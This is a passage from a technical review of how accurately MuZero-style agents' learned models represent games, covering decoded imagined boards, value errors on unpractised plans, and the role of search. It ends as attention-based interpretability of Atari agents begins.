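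*LightZero* (2023), a benchmark of programs in MuZero's family, supports that explanation. Removing the loss badly hurt performance in Pong, where the input is an image. In LunarLander, where the input is a short list of numbers, the loss gave only a minor advantage. In noughts and crosses it slowed early learning in one set-up. The benchmark also tracked cosine similarity over 800,000 steps of training:

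| Game | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.875 | 0.987 |
| LunarLander | 0.913 | 0.974 |
| Noughts and crosses | 0.782 | 0.662 |

The untrained networks already scored between 0.78 and 0.91, so a score such as 0.9 is less impressive than it sounds. In noughts and crosses, the codes moved apart during training. *LightZero* links this to successive boards differing in only one square, and leaves the search for a better board-game loss to others.

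Reconstruction losses have a similar effect. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), adding one to MuZero left final performance relatively unchanged but sped up early learning in every environment except one. The original MuZero played Atari well with neither loss, though it used far more data. Both losses seem to be ways to learn from less experience, which matters a great deal for robots but very little for a program that can play millions of games against itself.

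Later designers gave similar reasons. *UniZero* (2024) describes consistency losses as crucial to sample efficiency and stability, but criticises MuZero-style agents for accumulating errors as they unroll. *AdaPolicy* (2026), a method for controlling robots, traces the idea from MuZero through EfficientZero to TD-MPC and TD-MPC2, two agents that combine it with value learning. AdaPolicy's own network predicts a short sequence of robot actions and a latent state for what follows, and a second component uses that latent state to predict the next sequence. The error in the second prediction trains the first network. The robot then runs without the second component, so the look-ahead shapes the latent states during training but is not used for planning.

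### What the loss does for interpretation

De Vries and colleagues mainly wanted better performance, but they also mentioned interpretation. If unrolled states stay close to encoded ones, a person can match an imagined position with the real positions whose encoded states lie nearby. Decoding is also easier, because the decoder has to handle only one representation.

Ye and colleagues trained EfficientZero with and without the consistency loss, froze both networks, and trained a decoder for each to redraw the screen. Both decoders did well on the encoder's latent states. On unrolled states, the decoder for the agent trained with the loss produced recognisable screens, and the other decoder failed. The unrolled states of the agent trained without the loss may still have contained information about the next screen that its decoder could not read. Ye and colleagues describe the decoder as a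 mirror image of the encoder that recovers an observation from the encoder's latent state. If it learned only from such states, it may have failed for the same reason as the decoder in the car example, which ignored half of the numbers. Ye and colleagues also describe a shift between the two sets of latent states. Training a decoder on the unrolled states alone would help to show whether they encoded the information differently or had lost it. The agent trained without the loss also played much worse, so some information may well have been missing.

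Adding the consistency loss to make latent states readable also changes the agent. In de Vries and colleagues' experiments, the loss altered the feature they had discovered. Guei and colleagues, who used decoders to study MuZero's imagined states, set the weight of this loss to 1 in their Atari games and to 0 in Go and Gomoku. Their board-game agents could therefore develop separate codes for observed and imagined states, although the decoder was trained on both, which favours codes that one decoder can read. To check whether decoding affected play, they trained a second set of agents without the decoder and found similar strength overall. The Atari agents in this second set kept the consistency loss, so the comparison does not measure how much that loss changed the agents.

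## Decoding MuZero's imagined boards and Atari frames

Plots of latent states can show that two paths diverge, but not which stone or ghost is in the wrong place. Guei and colleagues therefore trained decoders to turn MuZero's latent states back into boards and screens. They wanted to explain why MuZero plays so well even though earlier studies had found its dynamics network inaccurate. They tested the board games 9x9 Go and Gomoku, and the Atari games Breakout, Pong (simple table tennis) and Ms. Pacman (a maze game where the player eats dots and avoids ghosts).

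MuZero's board-game agents mostly kept track of the board as they looked further ahead, but the latent states of its Atari agents tended to drift away from the real game. Summaries of this research often describe this drift as true of MuZero in general.

### Training the decoder with the agent

The agents were much smaller than the original MuZero. Guei and colleagues built them with the open-source framework presented in *MiniZero* (Wu, Guei and colleagues, 2023). The first version of the study, *Interpreting the Learned Model in MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024), identifies the algorithm as Gumbel MuZero, a variant that changes how moves are chosen at the root of the search so that it can learn from very few simulations. During training, the agents ran 16 simulations per move in the board games and 18 in Atari, compared with 800 and 50 for the original. They trained for 60,000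 steps instead of a million.

In Ms. Pacman, their agent averaged about 4,529 points. Schrittwieser and colleagues list 6,952 for a human player and 243,401 for the original MuZero. Because this agent scored below the human player, its results can't directly explain why MuZero is superhuman at Ms. Pacman. In Breakout and Pong, the small agents did beat the human scores.

The decoder has the encoder's layers in reverse order. For Go, it must reproduce 18 grids of zeros and ones, which record both players' stones over the last eight turns and whose turn it is. For Gomoku, there are four grids, which record only the current stones and the player to move. For Atari, the encoder receives eight frames, but the decoder reconstructs only the latest one.

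The decoding loss covered the encoder's latent state and the next five unrolled states. Its weight was 1 in the board games and 25 in Atari, where the pictures are harder to learn. The loss trains the encoder and the dynamics network along with the decoder, so it encourages latent states that a decoder can read.

### What the decoder drew in each game

Guei and colleagues compared real and decoded observations after 0, 1, 5, 10 and 20 unrolled steps. They also unrolled whole games from the opening position, giving the dynamics network every move but no further observations.

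| Game | From the encoder's latent state | After unrolling | Unrolled from the start of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Stones accurate | Clear for a few steps, blurry by 20 | Follows the real game |
| Gomoku | A few blurry, wrong stones | Clear for a few steps, blurrier by 20 | Follows the real game |
| Breakout | Ball missing | Score, paddle and bricks can blur | Departs from the real game |
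| Ms. Pacman | No moving object clear | Score, Pacman and ghosts can blur | Departs from the real game |
| Pong | Ball blurry | Score and ball can blur | Departs from the real game |

Some of the errors were present before any unrolling. The ball in Breakout was already missing then, so its absence ten steps later doesn't show that the dynamics network lost it. The same is true of the ghosts in Ms. Pacman and some of the wrong stones in Gomoku. Guei and colleagues attribute the Gomoku errors to the larger board, which has 225 points, compared with 81 in their version of Go.

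The last column of the table comes from plots that Guei and colleagues made using principal component analysis. They applied it to the pictures, whereas de Vries and colleagues had applied it to the latent states. In Go and Gomoku, the path of decoded boards stayed with the path of real boards for the whole game. In the Atari games, the two paths stayed together only when the dynamics network started from a real screen five steps earlier, which is as far as training had unrolled it.

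An unrolled latent state can evidently be far from the encoded one and still decode to roughly the right board. The Go and Gomoku agents had no consistency loss to prevent the kind of gap that de Vries and colleagues found between unrolled and encoded latent states, yet the boards decoded from their unrolled states still followed the game. In the first version's plots for Go, the cosine similarity between the two is only about 0.57 (plotted with a minus sign, presumably because it serves as a loss).

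The plots may make the agreement look closer than it is. Much of the variation they capture comes from the board filling up over a game. A single misplaced stone barely moves a point, so the paths can match even when individual stones are blurred.

Guei and colleagues attribute the much easier decoding of board games to their visual simplicity. Another explanation is that the moves alone determine most of the position. In Gomoku, stones never move or disappear, and the dynamics network receives the location of each new one, so a network that adds a stone at each location will have the right board after any number of steps. Captures make Go harder, but they also follow from the moves. In Ms. Pacman, the joystick commands don't reveal where the ghosts go. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* notes that its MuZero agent, which received four frames at a time, could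 not predict when the ghosts would change from edible to dangerous. These five games can't separate the two explanations, because the visually simple games are also the ones whose moves determine the position.

### Errors over a thousand games

Pictures of a few positions might not be representative, so Guei and colleagues also measured errors over 500 games from the end of training and 500 from the beginning. For each moment in a game, they compared the decoded observation with the real one and the unrolled latent state with the encoder's. They also compared the policies and values computed from those two states and, in Atari, the predicted rewards with the real ones.

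Errors were generally larger in games from early in training, because the fully trained agent no longer played that way and the positions were unfamiliar to it. The decoded pictures were also worse, with blurry, misplaced stones and, in Atari, missing bricks and ghosts. This happened even when the decoder worked from the encoder's latent states, so the encoder and decoder also depend on familiar positions.

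In the recent games, errors mostly grew as MuZero unrolled further, but not steadily. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, they levelled off after about 100 steps. In Go, the errors in the latent state, policy and value rose and fell from move to move because predictions for the second player's moves were worse.

In Pong, the value and reward errors spiked at regular intervals, which Guei and colleagues attribute to points predicted at slightly the wrong time. Such errors can matter less for planning than their size suggests. If the agent scores on step 40 and the network predicts the point on step 41, the squared error is 1 on each step, the same as if the network had missed one point and predicted another that never happened. But for planning, a delay of one step changes the value of the point by only 0.3%.

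The value errors measure the difference between the unrolled value and the value computed from the encoder's latent state. If the encoder's value is wrong and the unrolled value matches it, the error is zero.

### Illegal moves and finished games

MuZero's search can include moves that break the rules. Guei and colleagues decoded every node of a small Gomoku search tree in which Black was about to win. The nodes for legal positions decoded to accurate boards. The other five decoded to blurred boards; one followed a move onto an occupied point, and four continued the game after Black had completed five in a row.

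The policy gave these moves very little weight. In the tree, the legal moves have prior probabilities between 0.11 and 0.97, while the move onto the occupied point has 0.0005. Schrittwieser and colleagues had explained that MuZero can do without a legality check inside the tree because the network quickly learns not to predict moves that never occur in its training games. The four moves after the end of the game have priors between 0.005 and 0.010, close to the 0.0044 that each point would get if the policy were spread evenly over the board. A nearly even spread makes sense for a position where no move matters.

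More surprisingly, the value for Black remains 0.995 (1 is a certain win) in a node where White also completes five in a row after Black has already won. A person couldn't tell who had won from a blurred picture with two winning rows, so the latent state must contain some trace of the result that the picture doesn't show.

To test this more widely, Guei and colleagues unrolled 500 games from the opening to the end and then continued for another 100 steps. The values stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end, after which Guei and colleagues describe them in the first version of their paper as "significantly inaccurate". The original MuZero's training helps explain why the values stayed accurate for those ten steps. Its designers treated a finished game as a position that never changes, so the network learned to keep predicting the same result. If the smaller agents were trained in the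 same way, they were trained to do this for at most five steps at a time.

This is useful because positions past the end of the game make up a larger share of the search tree as the game nears its finish, and a larger share in larger trees. If their values were wrong, the search would become unreliable while the game was being decided.

Guei and colleagues read the blur as a sign that MuZero is unfamiliar with these positions. The blur may equally come from the decoder, which had no correct picture to learn from because no real board exists after an illegal move or the end of a game. The prediction network's good values show that a latent state can be useful to one network even when another cannot decode it.

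### Whether the errors average out

Guei and colleagues attribute MuZero's strength mainly to its search averaging many values. Suppose a line of play leads through four positions, each with a correct value of 0.5, and the values predicted from the unrolled latent states are 0.6, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.1. The errors grow from 0.1 to 0.4, but they alternate in direction, so the average is 0.45, which is wrong by only 0.05. If errors of the same sizes were all upwards, the predicted values would be 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Their average would be 0.75, which is wrong by 0.25, whereas stopping after one step would give an error of only 0.1.

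To find out which case is closer, they took *N* consecutive positions from played games, averaged their values once using the encoder's latent states and once using unrolled ones, and squared the difference between the two averages. In Go and Gomoku, *N* = 15 corresponds to the average depth of a search with 400 simulations, and *N* = 30 to one with more than 10,000.

In Go, the error was much lower for *N* = 15 and *N* = 30 than for *N* = 1, as expected if overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. Gomoku was similar, though its games last only 30 to 40 moves, which is too short to conclude much about *N* = 30. Gomoku's error for *N* = 1 levelled off at about 0.2. This is the squared error of values between −1 and 1, so a typical value was wrong by about 0.45, which is a lot for a single position.

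In Pong, averaging made no difference. Guei and colleagues conclude that the values there are consistently too high or consistently too low, within a limited range. Such an error can be harmless if it affects every move equally, since the best move still has the highest value. This explanation differs from cancellation, and it fails when some moves are overestimated more than others. If move A is worth 0.5 and move B 0.6, overestimating A alone by 0.25 is enough to make the search choose the wrong move.

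Guei and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. MuZero's search is based on a method that finds the best move if it runs long enough. If each value equals the true value plus an error, the average equals the true value plus the average error, so the search still finds the best move as long as the average error shrinks to zero. The algebra is correct, but they assume from their measurements that the average error does shrink to zero.

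How much averaging helps depends on whether the errors are independent. For errors that are zero on average, with variance σ² and a correlation of ρ between any two of them, the expected squared error of the average is

σ² · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

With σ² = 0.2 and *N* = 15, averaging reduces the error variance fifteenfold to 0.013 if the errors are independent (ρ = 0). With ρ = 0.5, the variance is 0.107, and further averaging cannot bring it below 0.1. The errors in the values below a move are probably somewhat correlated, because one network produces those values from closely related positions. The tests also followed moves that had actually been played, but a search tree contains many moves that would never be played.

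Errors on such moves appear not to cancel. *On the role of planning* replaced MuZero's search with breadth-first search, which tries every move in turn instead of favouring the likely ones. Performance collapsed, even with a perfect simulator in place of the dynamics network. In the puzzle game Sokoban, which has five possible moves, five steps of breadth-first search amount to picking the move with the highest value. This agent played substantially worse than one that used the policy alone. Values for unlikely moves were apparently too unreliable to compare, so MuZero seems to depend on its policy to keep the search away from those moves.

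Averaging can also cause mistakes. In a game where almost every wrong move loses, a winning position may have mostly losing positions below it, so the averages for good and bad moves can become hard to tell apart. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, proved that in artificial games of this kind, more search can lead to worse decisions even when every value is correct. Their proof requires far more exploration than is normal. For 100 simulations, the exploration constant has to be about 330, while the corresponding constant in MuZero's somewhat different formula is 1.25. The theorem doesn't show that MuZero has this problem, but it does mean that averaging isn't a general remedy for errors.

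A simpler part of the explanation is that MuZero starts the search for each move from a real observation. An error in a board imagined 20 steps ahead can affect the current decision, but it doesn't carry over to the next search. With 400 simulations, the average search depth in Go and Gomoku is about 15 steps, so much of the search uses boards that are less blurred than those at 20 steps.

### When more search makes play worse

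Averaging did not correct the errors in every game. Guei and colleagues varied the number of simulations per move and compared performance with a baseline of 400. The Go and Gomoku agents kept improving with more search. The Pong agent stayed the same because its score was already nearly perfect. The Breakout and Ms. Pacman agents got worse once the number of simulations reached the thousands.

This fits the decoded pictures, because the games with the best unrolled boards also benefited from more search. But the averaging tests covered only Go, Gomoku and Pong, which Guei and colleagues chose because the dynamics networks for those games were comparatively robust. Nobody measured whether the errors cancelled in the two games where large searches failed.

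In the first version of the paper, Guei and colleagues took the decline as a sign that unrolling errors accumulate and harm the search. In the July 2025 revision, which they list as accepted by *IEEE Transactions on Artificial Intelligence*, they describe the errors as only a possible cause. This caution is justified because a poor value function can produce the same decline. *On the role of planning* found that, in a simplified version of Ms. Pacman with unfamiliar mazes, performance with the learned model dropped after 125 simulations. With a perfect simulator, performance also began to drop, but only at 3,125 simulations. Errors in the dynamics network probably made the decline start earlier, but they can't explain the decline with the simulator.

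For Ms. Pacman, the same paper gives stronger evidence that the model is at fault. Replacing the dynamics network with the simulator more than doubled the agent's score at 625 simulations. Some of that gain may come from information that the simulator contains but the screen doesn't show, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible.

### Agents trained to be readable

The study's main weakness as evidence about MuZero is that the decoder helped shape the latent states it decoded. Ordinary MuZero can leave a stone out of its latent state if the stone doesn't matter for play, but the decoding loss penalizes that omission. The Go results therefore show that a MuZero-style agent can keep a readable board through a long series of imagined moves, but not that an agent trained in the ordinary way does so.

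The failures carry over somewhat better to ordinary agents. The ghosts in Ms. Pacman are unclear even when training rewards the agent for making them visible, so there is little reason to expect an ordinary agent to represent them more readably. But a ghost, like the ball in Breakout, may be missing as much because it fills so few pixels as because of what the agent represents.

A better test would fit decoders to an ordinary MuZero agent only after training, as Ye and colleagues did with EfficientZero. Guei and colleagues observe that their Atari pictures are much clearer than those from that experiment, and suggest that the higher weight on their decoding loss is the reason. But a decoder fitted to a frozen agent can't influence the latent states, so the difference may come from joint training itself.

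Other evidence shows that a decoding loss can change what the dynamics network learns. *On the role of planning* trained a variant of MuZero that chose its moves from the policy and used search only to compute its learning targets. On Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings a two-part pendulum upright, this variant earned essentially no reward unless it was trained with a reconstruction loss. The paper concludes that without the loss the model was "impoverished" in a way that made errors compound. Full MuZero learned the task with or without the loss, so a strong agent's final score can hide a considerable difference in its model.

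### Strength did not track readability

Guei and colleagues compared the playing strength of agents trained with and without a decoder. The board-game scores are Elo ratings from 200 games against the agents without a decoder, whose rating was fixed at 1,000. The Atari scores are average points over the last 100 training games.

| Game | With decoder | Without decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 1,089 | 1,000 |
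| Gomoku | 1,049 | 1,000 |
| Breakout | 359 | 383 |
| Ms. Pacman | 4,529 | 3,733 |
| Pong | 19.7 | 20.1 |

An advantage of 89 Elo points means winning about 62% of games, so the Go agent with a decoder was probably stronger than this particular opponent. Whether the decoder made it stronger is another matter. Guei and colleagues also trained Go and Breakout agents with different weights for the two added losses, and report one score for each combination:

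| Weight of consistency loss | Go, decoder weight 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,131 | 919 | 1,089 | 947 |
| 1 | 965 | 1,035 | 977 | 1,040 |

| Weight of consistency loss | Breakout, decoder weight 1 | 15 | 25 | 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 351 | 351 | 331 | 367 |
| 1 | 384 | 382 | 359 | 359 |

The Go ratings span 212 points with no clear pattern. An 89-point difference between two agents is well within that range, so chance differences between training runs could easily explain it.

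The pictures, however, did vary with the decoder's weight. In Go they were clear in every setting, but stones appeared in the wrong place when the weight was below 1. The errors occurred in a ko, where the players could capture a single stone in turn and repeat the same position forever if the rules didn't forbid immediate recapture. A player who gets the stones wrong there may misjudge which moves are legal. Both the highest-rated Go agent, with a decoder weight of 0.1, and the lowest-rated, with a weight of 0.5, were in the range where these errors appeared.

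The same pattern is clearer in Breakout. The pictures were mostly wrong at decoder weights of 1 and 15 and much better at 25 and above, and the consistency loss made them much clearer. The highest score, 384, came from an agent with a decoder weight of 1. Guei and colleagues chose a different agent for their main analysis because it combined good pictures with stable training, and it scored 359. Very high decoder weights sometimes caused sudden jumps in the decoding loss that damaged the pictures and the play.

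*UniZero* reports a similar result for a later agent that also plans in latent states. Adding a decoding loss made little difference to the agent's performance in Pong or in VisualMatch, a memory test. The agent's designers infer that its latent states mainly encode what the task requires, so it doesn't need to reconstruct the screen.

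## How accurately MuZero's model judges plans it has not practised

MuZero's model is trained to predict values, so blurred boards and diverging latent states would matter little if those predictions were still correct. Grimm and colleagues could link a low training loss to accurate values only for the policy that generated the games. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured how accurately trained models predict values for that policy and for others.

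### Comparing predicted and real rewards

He and colleagues trained 30 agents on CartPole, 30 on a version of LunarLander without chance events and 20 on Breakout, and saved each agent's networks at several points in training. For Breakout, they used EfficientZero's code but switched off its additions, such as the consistency loss.

They took a situation from the agent's own games and a list of actions, carried out the actions in the real environment and added up the rewards. Then they encoded the same situation, unrolled the dynamics network with the same actions and added up the predicted rewards, without using the prediction network's values. The difference between the two sums is the value prediction error. In CartPole, for example, the agent earns a point for each step that the pole stays up. If eight pushes to the left would topple the pole after five steps, but the dynamics network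 predicts a point for all eight, the error is 3 (ignoring the discount).

To evaluate a whole policy, they averaged the signed differences over the action sequences the policy would choose, then took the absolute value of the average. Overestimates and underestimates can therefore cancel, so a policy's error may be small even when the errors for single sequences are large.

### Errors grow away from the agent's own play

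The models should be most accurate for MuZero's own policy, because it generated their training data. Over short horizons, the errors for this policy were close to zero in all three environments. They grew with longer horizons, even though no horizon exceeded the number of steps the models were unrolled in training (ten in CartPole and LunarLander, five in Breakout). So the models were not fully value equivalent even for the policy that collected their data.

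He and colleagues then tried all 256 possible sequences of eight actions in each CartPole situation, and every sequence of four actions in the other two environments. They ranked the sequences by how likely MuZero was to choose them. The error tended to be larger for less likely sequences in all three environments and throughout training. This trend seemed to become clearer as training went on, possibly because the agents settled on fewer lines of play.

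No sensible player would choose many of those sequences, so large errors on them might be harmless. A more relevant test evaluated saved models on the agent's policies from different stages of training. Each model was most accurate for the policy saved at the same stage. In CartPole and LunarLander, early models made large errors about the agent's later policies. The pattern was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for good and bad policies to earn different rewards. When He and colleagues extended the horizon to 50 steps in all three environments, the errors were much larger and the mismatch was more pronounced.

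The model's errors in evaluating better policies limit how much planning can improve on the agent's current one. Suppose a careful landing earns 200 points and the agent's usual landing earns 100. If the model predicts 50 points for the careful landing, the search will reject it, and running more simulations will not help.

### How the policy keeps the search on familiar ground

The prediction network's policy, called the policy prior when it guides the search, can keep a move out of the search altogether. Suppose move A has a prior of 0.99 and move B one of 0.01, every simulation through A returns a value of 0.5, and an untried move is given a value of 0. After 49 simulations through A, its score is 0.5 + 1.25 × 0.99 × 7 ÷ 50 = 0.67, while B's is 1.25 × 0.01 × 7 = 0.09. So all 50 simulations that MuZero runs for an Atari move would go through A. With equal priors, the third simulation would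 have gone through B.

To save time, AlphaZero uses a policy prior. According to He and colleagues, the prior has a second benefit in MuZero, because it favours the moves that the model predicts best. They tested this by comparing ordinary search, which the prior guides, with a "free" search that gave every move the same prior. In CartPole, after 2,000 training steps, the guided search stayed closer to the policy and its simulated paths had smaller value errors.

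They also measured how well the agents played with each kind of search, using either the learned model or the true one. To isolate the model's contribution, they replaced the prediction network's values with the total reward from random moves played inside the model. Free search with the learned model worked somewhat in CartPole, though far less well than with the true model, and failed completely in LunarLander and Breakout. Guided search with the learned model did better. Given enough simulations, it improved on the policy alone in CartPole and LunarLander, but by much less than search with the true model did. In Breakout it never beat the policy alone.

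These failures probably overstate the weakness of ordinary MuZero. The random play ran for up to 16 steps in CartPole, 128 in LunarLander and 32 in Breakout, well beyond the number of steps the model is unrolled for in training, and random moves are the kind whose results the model predicts worst. When search used the prediction network's values instead of random play, it clearly outperformed the policy alone in all three environments throughout training. But He and colleagues point out that some of that gain may come from the values rather than the dynamics network.

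### How much of the strength comes from search

In 2020, before these measurements, a group at DeepMind studied which uses of search make MuZero strong. MuZero uses search to compute training targets, to choose moves during training and to choose moves during evaluation. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* reports what happened when the group removed some of these uses in eight tasks, including Go, Sokoban, Ms. Pacman and three simulated control problems. Scores are scaled so that an untrained policy gets 0% and full MuZero gets 100%.

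| What the agent used deep search for | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (one step of look-ahead for the targets) | 46.7% |
| Training targets | 68.5% |
| Moves in training games | 66.7% |
| Targets and moves in training | 90.3% |
| Targets and moves in training, and moves in tests | 100% |

Search helped mostly during training. A trained agent that chose its moves from the policy alone, without search, kept about nine-tenths of its score. The exceptions were Acrobot and Go, where search during play made a large difference.

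Deep search was rarely necessary for training either. The group limited the search tree to one, two, three or five steps, or left it unlimited, and measured how strong the resulting policy was. In most environments the depth made little difference, and even in Sokoban and Go a tree two steps deep gave reasonable results. Unlimited depth helped in Go, Sokoban, Acrobot and Ms. Pacman, and hurt in Minipacman, the simplified version of Ms. Pacman.

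Search may add little to an agent's score even when the model is good, because a policy that is already close to the best possible leaves little room for improvement. Replacing the learned model with a perfect simulator raised the median score by only about two percentage points. High scores on these tasks are therefore weak evidence about the model's quality, since agents could get most of the score without consulting it during play.

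### Unfamiliar positions, levels and tasks

All of He and colleagues' tests started from situations that the agent had reached by itself. In *Agents Explore the Environment Beyond Good Actions to Improve Their Model*, Unverzagt (2023) went further by testing agents in every noughts and crosses position where the choice of move affects the result. The agents were a version of MuZero with a consistency loss. When trained in the usual way, on their own games, they made an average of 340 bad decisions across two tests of each position, one with search and one without.

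Unverzagt then kept the same networks and changed only the training games. The agent began each game by playing much more randomly, then switched to its best play at a random point. The average number of bad decisions fell to 0.8. The ordinary agents could have learned the whole game, but their training games had covered too little of it.

For one ordinary agent, Unverzagt lists the bad decisions separately for positions that can arise when both sides play perfectly. Subtracting these from the total gives the figures for all other positions:

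| Positions | Policy alone | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable by perfect play | 35 | 25 |
| All others | 166 | 185 |

Search reduced the mistakes in the first group and slightly increased them in the second. This is only one network, but we would expect this pattern from He and colleagues' results. In one of the unfamiliar positions, Unverzagt found that the model gave a good value to a losing move.

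AlphaZero, which searches with the real rules, has a related weakness. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) found that its value errors were highest in positions it had rarely or never visited in training. Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, studied the consequences of such errors in a small maze with two walls, each with one opening. They trained the networks with the openings on opposite sides, then swapped the sides and gave the search a correct model of the new maze. AlphaZero still failed, even with a relatively large number of simulations. Its networks gave high values to the squares near the old opening, and walking into the wall there carried no penalty except a 5% discount per step, so the search kept returning to the same spot. A modified search solved the new maze with the same networks. It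 did not revisit squares, kept its tree from one move to the next and had no exploration bonus.

So a correct model is not enough to plan well in a changed situation. MuZero would have the same outdated values and also a dynamics network that had learned the old maze.

MuZero handles new situations fairly well when its training is varied. Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, trained it on 500 levels of each of 16 Atari-like games and tested it on new levels. On a scale from the lowest possible score (0) to the highest (1), it averaged 0.50. A similar agent without a model or search scored 0.36. Training that agent to predict values five steps ahead, without using the predictions to plan, raised its score to 0.45. About two-thirds of MuZero's advantage therefore came from learning a model and a third from planning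 with it. This supports a suggestion by He and colleagues that the model may contribute mainly by helping the networks represent policies and values.

New tasks were much harder than new levels. Anand and colleagues trained MuZero on ten tasks for a simulated robot arm, then gave it tasks with different goals. It succeeded 97.6% of the time on the training tasks and 26.5% of the time on the new ones. With 45 training tasks, the rates were 77.2% and 17.7%. They suspect that a model trained on values mainly keeps the information its training tasks need. But the agent also had to discover what the new tasks rewarded, so the model may not be the main cause of the drop.

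Other latent models can do better in new surroundings. *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (2025) trained one without rewards and used it to plan routes through mazes. The model succeeded in new mazes after training on as few as five, while the model-free methods in the comparison failed. The study did not include MuZero, but it suggests that the limits described here come from MuZero's training signal and data rather than from planning in latent states itself.

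### From superb play to a true model

It is tempting to infer from MuZero's results that its model must represent the game. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. MuZero plays superbly.
2. It does so by planning with its model.
3. Planning produces superb play only if the model is right about what the available moves lead to.
4. Therefore the model represents the game.

MuZero plays well by planning in Go, but planning adds little in most of the other tasks, where the trained policy earns nearly the whole score without search. Planning can work without a model that is right about all the available moves, because the policy prior removes most of them from consideration. The model has to be roughly right only about the few that remain. The agents trained by He and colleagues played far better than they could have by searching with their models without the prior.

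Even a model with perfect values might not represent the whole game, as the strip game with the irrelevant stone showed. Anand and colleagues provide some direct evidence of this. They trained a decoder on an ordinary MuZero agent's latent states without changing those states. In Chaser, a maze game, the decoder could locate the player's character precisely in the current frame but not five steps ahead. When a reconstruction loss also trained the latent states, the decoder could still locate the character five steps ahead. These results come from example frames, and a different decoder might have recovered more.

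Strong play shows that the policy, the values and the search together pick good moves in the situations the agent meets. Schrittwieser and colleagues also reported that MuZero played Go better when it searched for longer, which implies that the values are fairly accurate along the lines of play the search follows.

There is also a theorem that derives a model from competence, but it requires competence of a much broader kind. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue many different goals, each a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals. Suppose its chance of reaching any of these goals is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Then an observer can work out the probability *P* of any transition in the environment from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

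√[ 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Richens and colleagues' method offers an agent a choice between two goals and infers from its choice which one is more likely to succeed. If the agent is perfect at sequences of 51 sub-goals, the method can estimate the probability of an event that happens half the time with an error of at most 0.1. They also prove that this inference is impossible for an agent that is only good at goals one step away. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main result to agents that act partly at random and to less general agents.

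A MuZero agent trained on Go has only one goal, winning, so nobody can query it in this way. The theorem also concerns information in the agent's policy. Richens and colleagues state that the theorem doesn't establish whether the agent uses that information to plan, so it would not show that MuZero's dynamics network is accurate.

### Reading the search tree as a forecast

MuZero's model arguably needs to be accurate only where the agent goes, at least for playing. Each search starts from a real observation, and the policy changes gradually, so new games keep supplying data about the moves that the agent has begun to favour. If the model overrates a move, MuZero will tend to play it, get a poor result and learn from that. An underrated move rarely gets this correction because the agent seldom plays it, although random noise in the priors during training gives it an occasional chance.

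An opponent can still exploit a program's weakness in positions it has not practised. Unverzagt cites KataGo, a leading Go program based on AlphaZero, which lost to a strategy simple enough for an amateur to follow. The strategy worked by steering the game into positions that KataGo never reached in its games against itself.

The reply doesn't help someone who reads the search tree to find out what would have happened after a different move. Suppose a commentator wants to know why MuZero rejected a sacrifice in chess. The tree may contain no simulation of the sacrifice, as with move B in the example above. If it contains three simulations that give a value of 0.2, the sacrifice may be bad or the model may be wrong about it, and the model is least reliable for such moves. The opponent's moves in the tree are also the ones that MuZero's policy favours, and another opponent might not choose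 them. Some of the moves after the first may even be illegal.

In a game, a commentator can check the model's judgement of a sacrifice by playing it on a real board and letting a strong program continue from there. He et al. used the same kind of check when they compared each prediction with what happened in the real environment. People would most want to rely on the search tree where no simulator exists and trying the alternative would be costly or dangerous, but there they couldn't check it this way.

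## What an attention layer guarantees about the information an agent uses

MuZero's designers let its latent states represent anything that led to good predictions. Mott and colleagues restricted their Atari agent more tightly by making all information about the current screen pass through an attention layer. They claim that building attention into the agent offers "more assurance" about what causes its actions than other saliency methods do. We can use the agent's equations to work out what this design guarantees.

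### From the screen to an action

The agent receives a colour screen of 210 by 160 pixels. Two convolutional layers, which compute each output from a small window of the image, reduce the screen to the 27 by 20 grid. The next layer is a convolutional LSTM (long short-term memory). An LSTM carries numbers forward from one step to the next and learns what to keep and what to erase. *Convolutional LSTM Network* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2015) introduced the convolutional version to forecast rain from radar maps. Each cell of the grid has its own memory, which the network updates using the new input and the previous outputs of the neighbouring cells.

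In the Atari agent, this layer produces 128 numbers per cell. Eight of them form the cell's key and the other 120 form its value, which is unrelated to the forecast of future reward. The agent appends the same 64 fixed numbers, called the spatial basis, to both the key and the value. These numbers encode the cell's position as products of waves such as cos(πui/h)·cos(πvj/w), for row *i* and column *j* of a grid with *h* rows and *w* columns. Without the spatial basis, averaging over the grid would largely erase positions, and a ball in the top left corner would look much like a ball in the bottom right.

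A separate LSTM without a grid, the policy core, chooses the actions. From its state at the previous step, a small network computes four queries, one for each attention head. A query has 72 numbers, to match a key with its spatial basis. Each head then computes

score(i, j) = Σₗ qₗ · K(i, j, l)

A(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) ÷ Σ exp(score(i′, j′))

a(c) = Σ A(i, j) · V(i, j, c)

A cell's score is high when its key *K* matches the query *q*. Softmax turns the scores into the weights *A* of the attention map. The head's answer *a* is the average of the cells' values *V*, weighted by *A* and computed separately for each of the 184 numbers in a cell's value.

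If three cells in a strip have scores of 4, 0 and 0, their attention weights are 0.965, 0.018 and 0.018. If one of the value numbers is 0.5 in the first cell, −1 in the second and 1 in the third, the layer outputs 0.48 for that number, which is close to the first cell's 0.5.

Part of each query matches content and part matches position, so a head can attend to a kind of object or to a fixed place. Mott and colleagues call these "what" and "where" queries. In the racing game Enduro, one head used mostly content to track other cars, while another used mostly position to attend to the road just ahead of the player's car.

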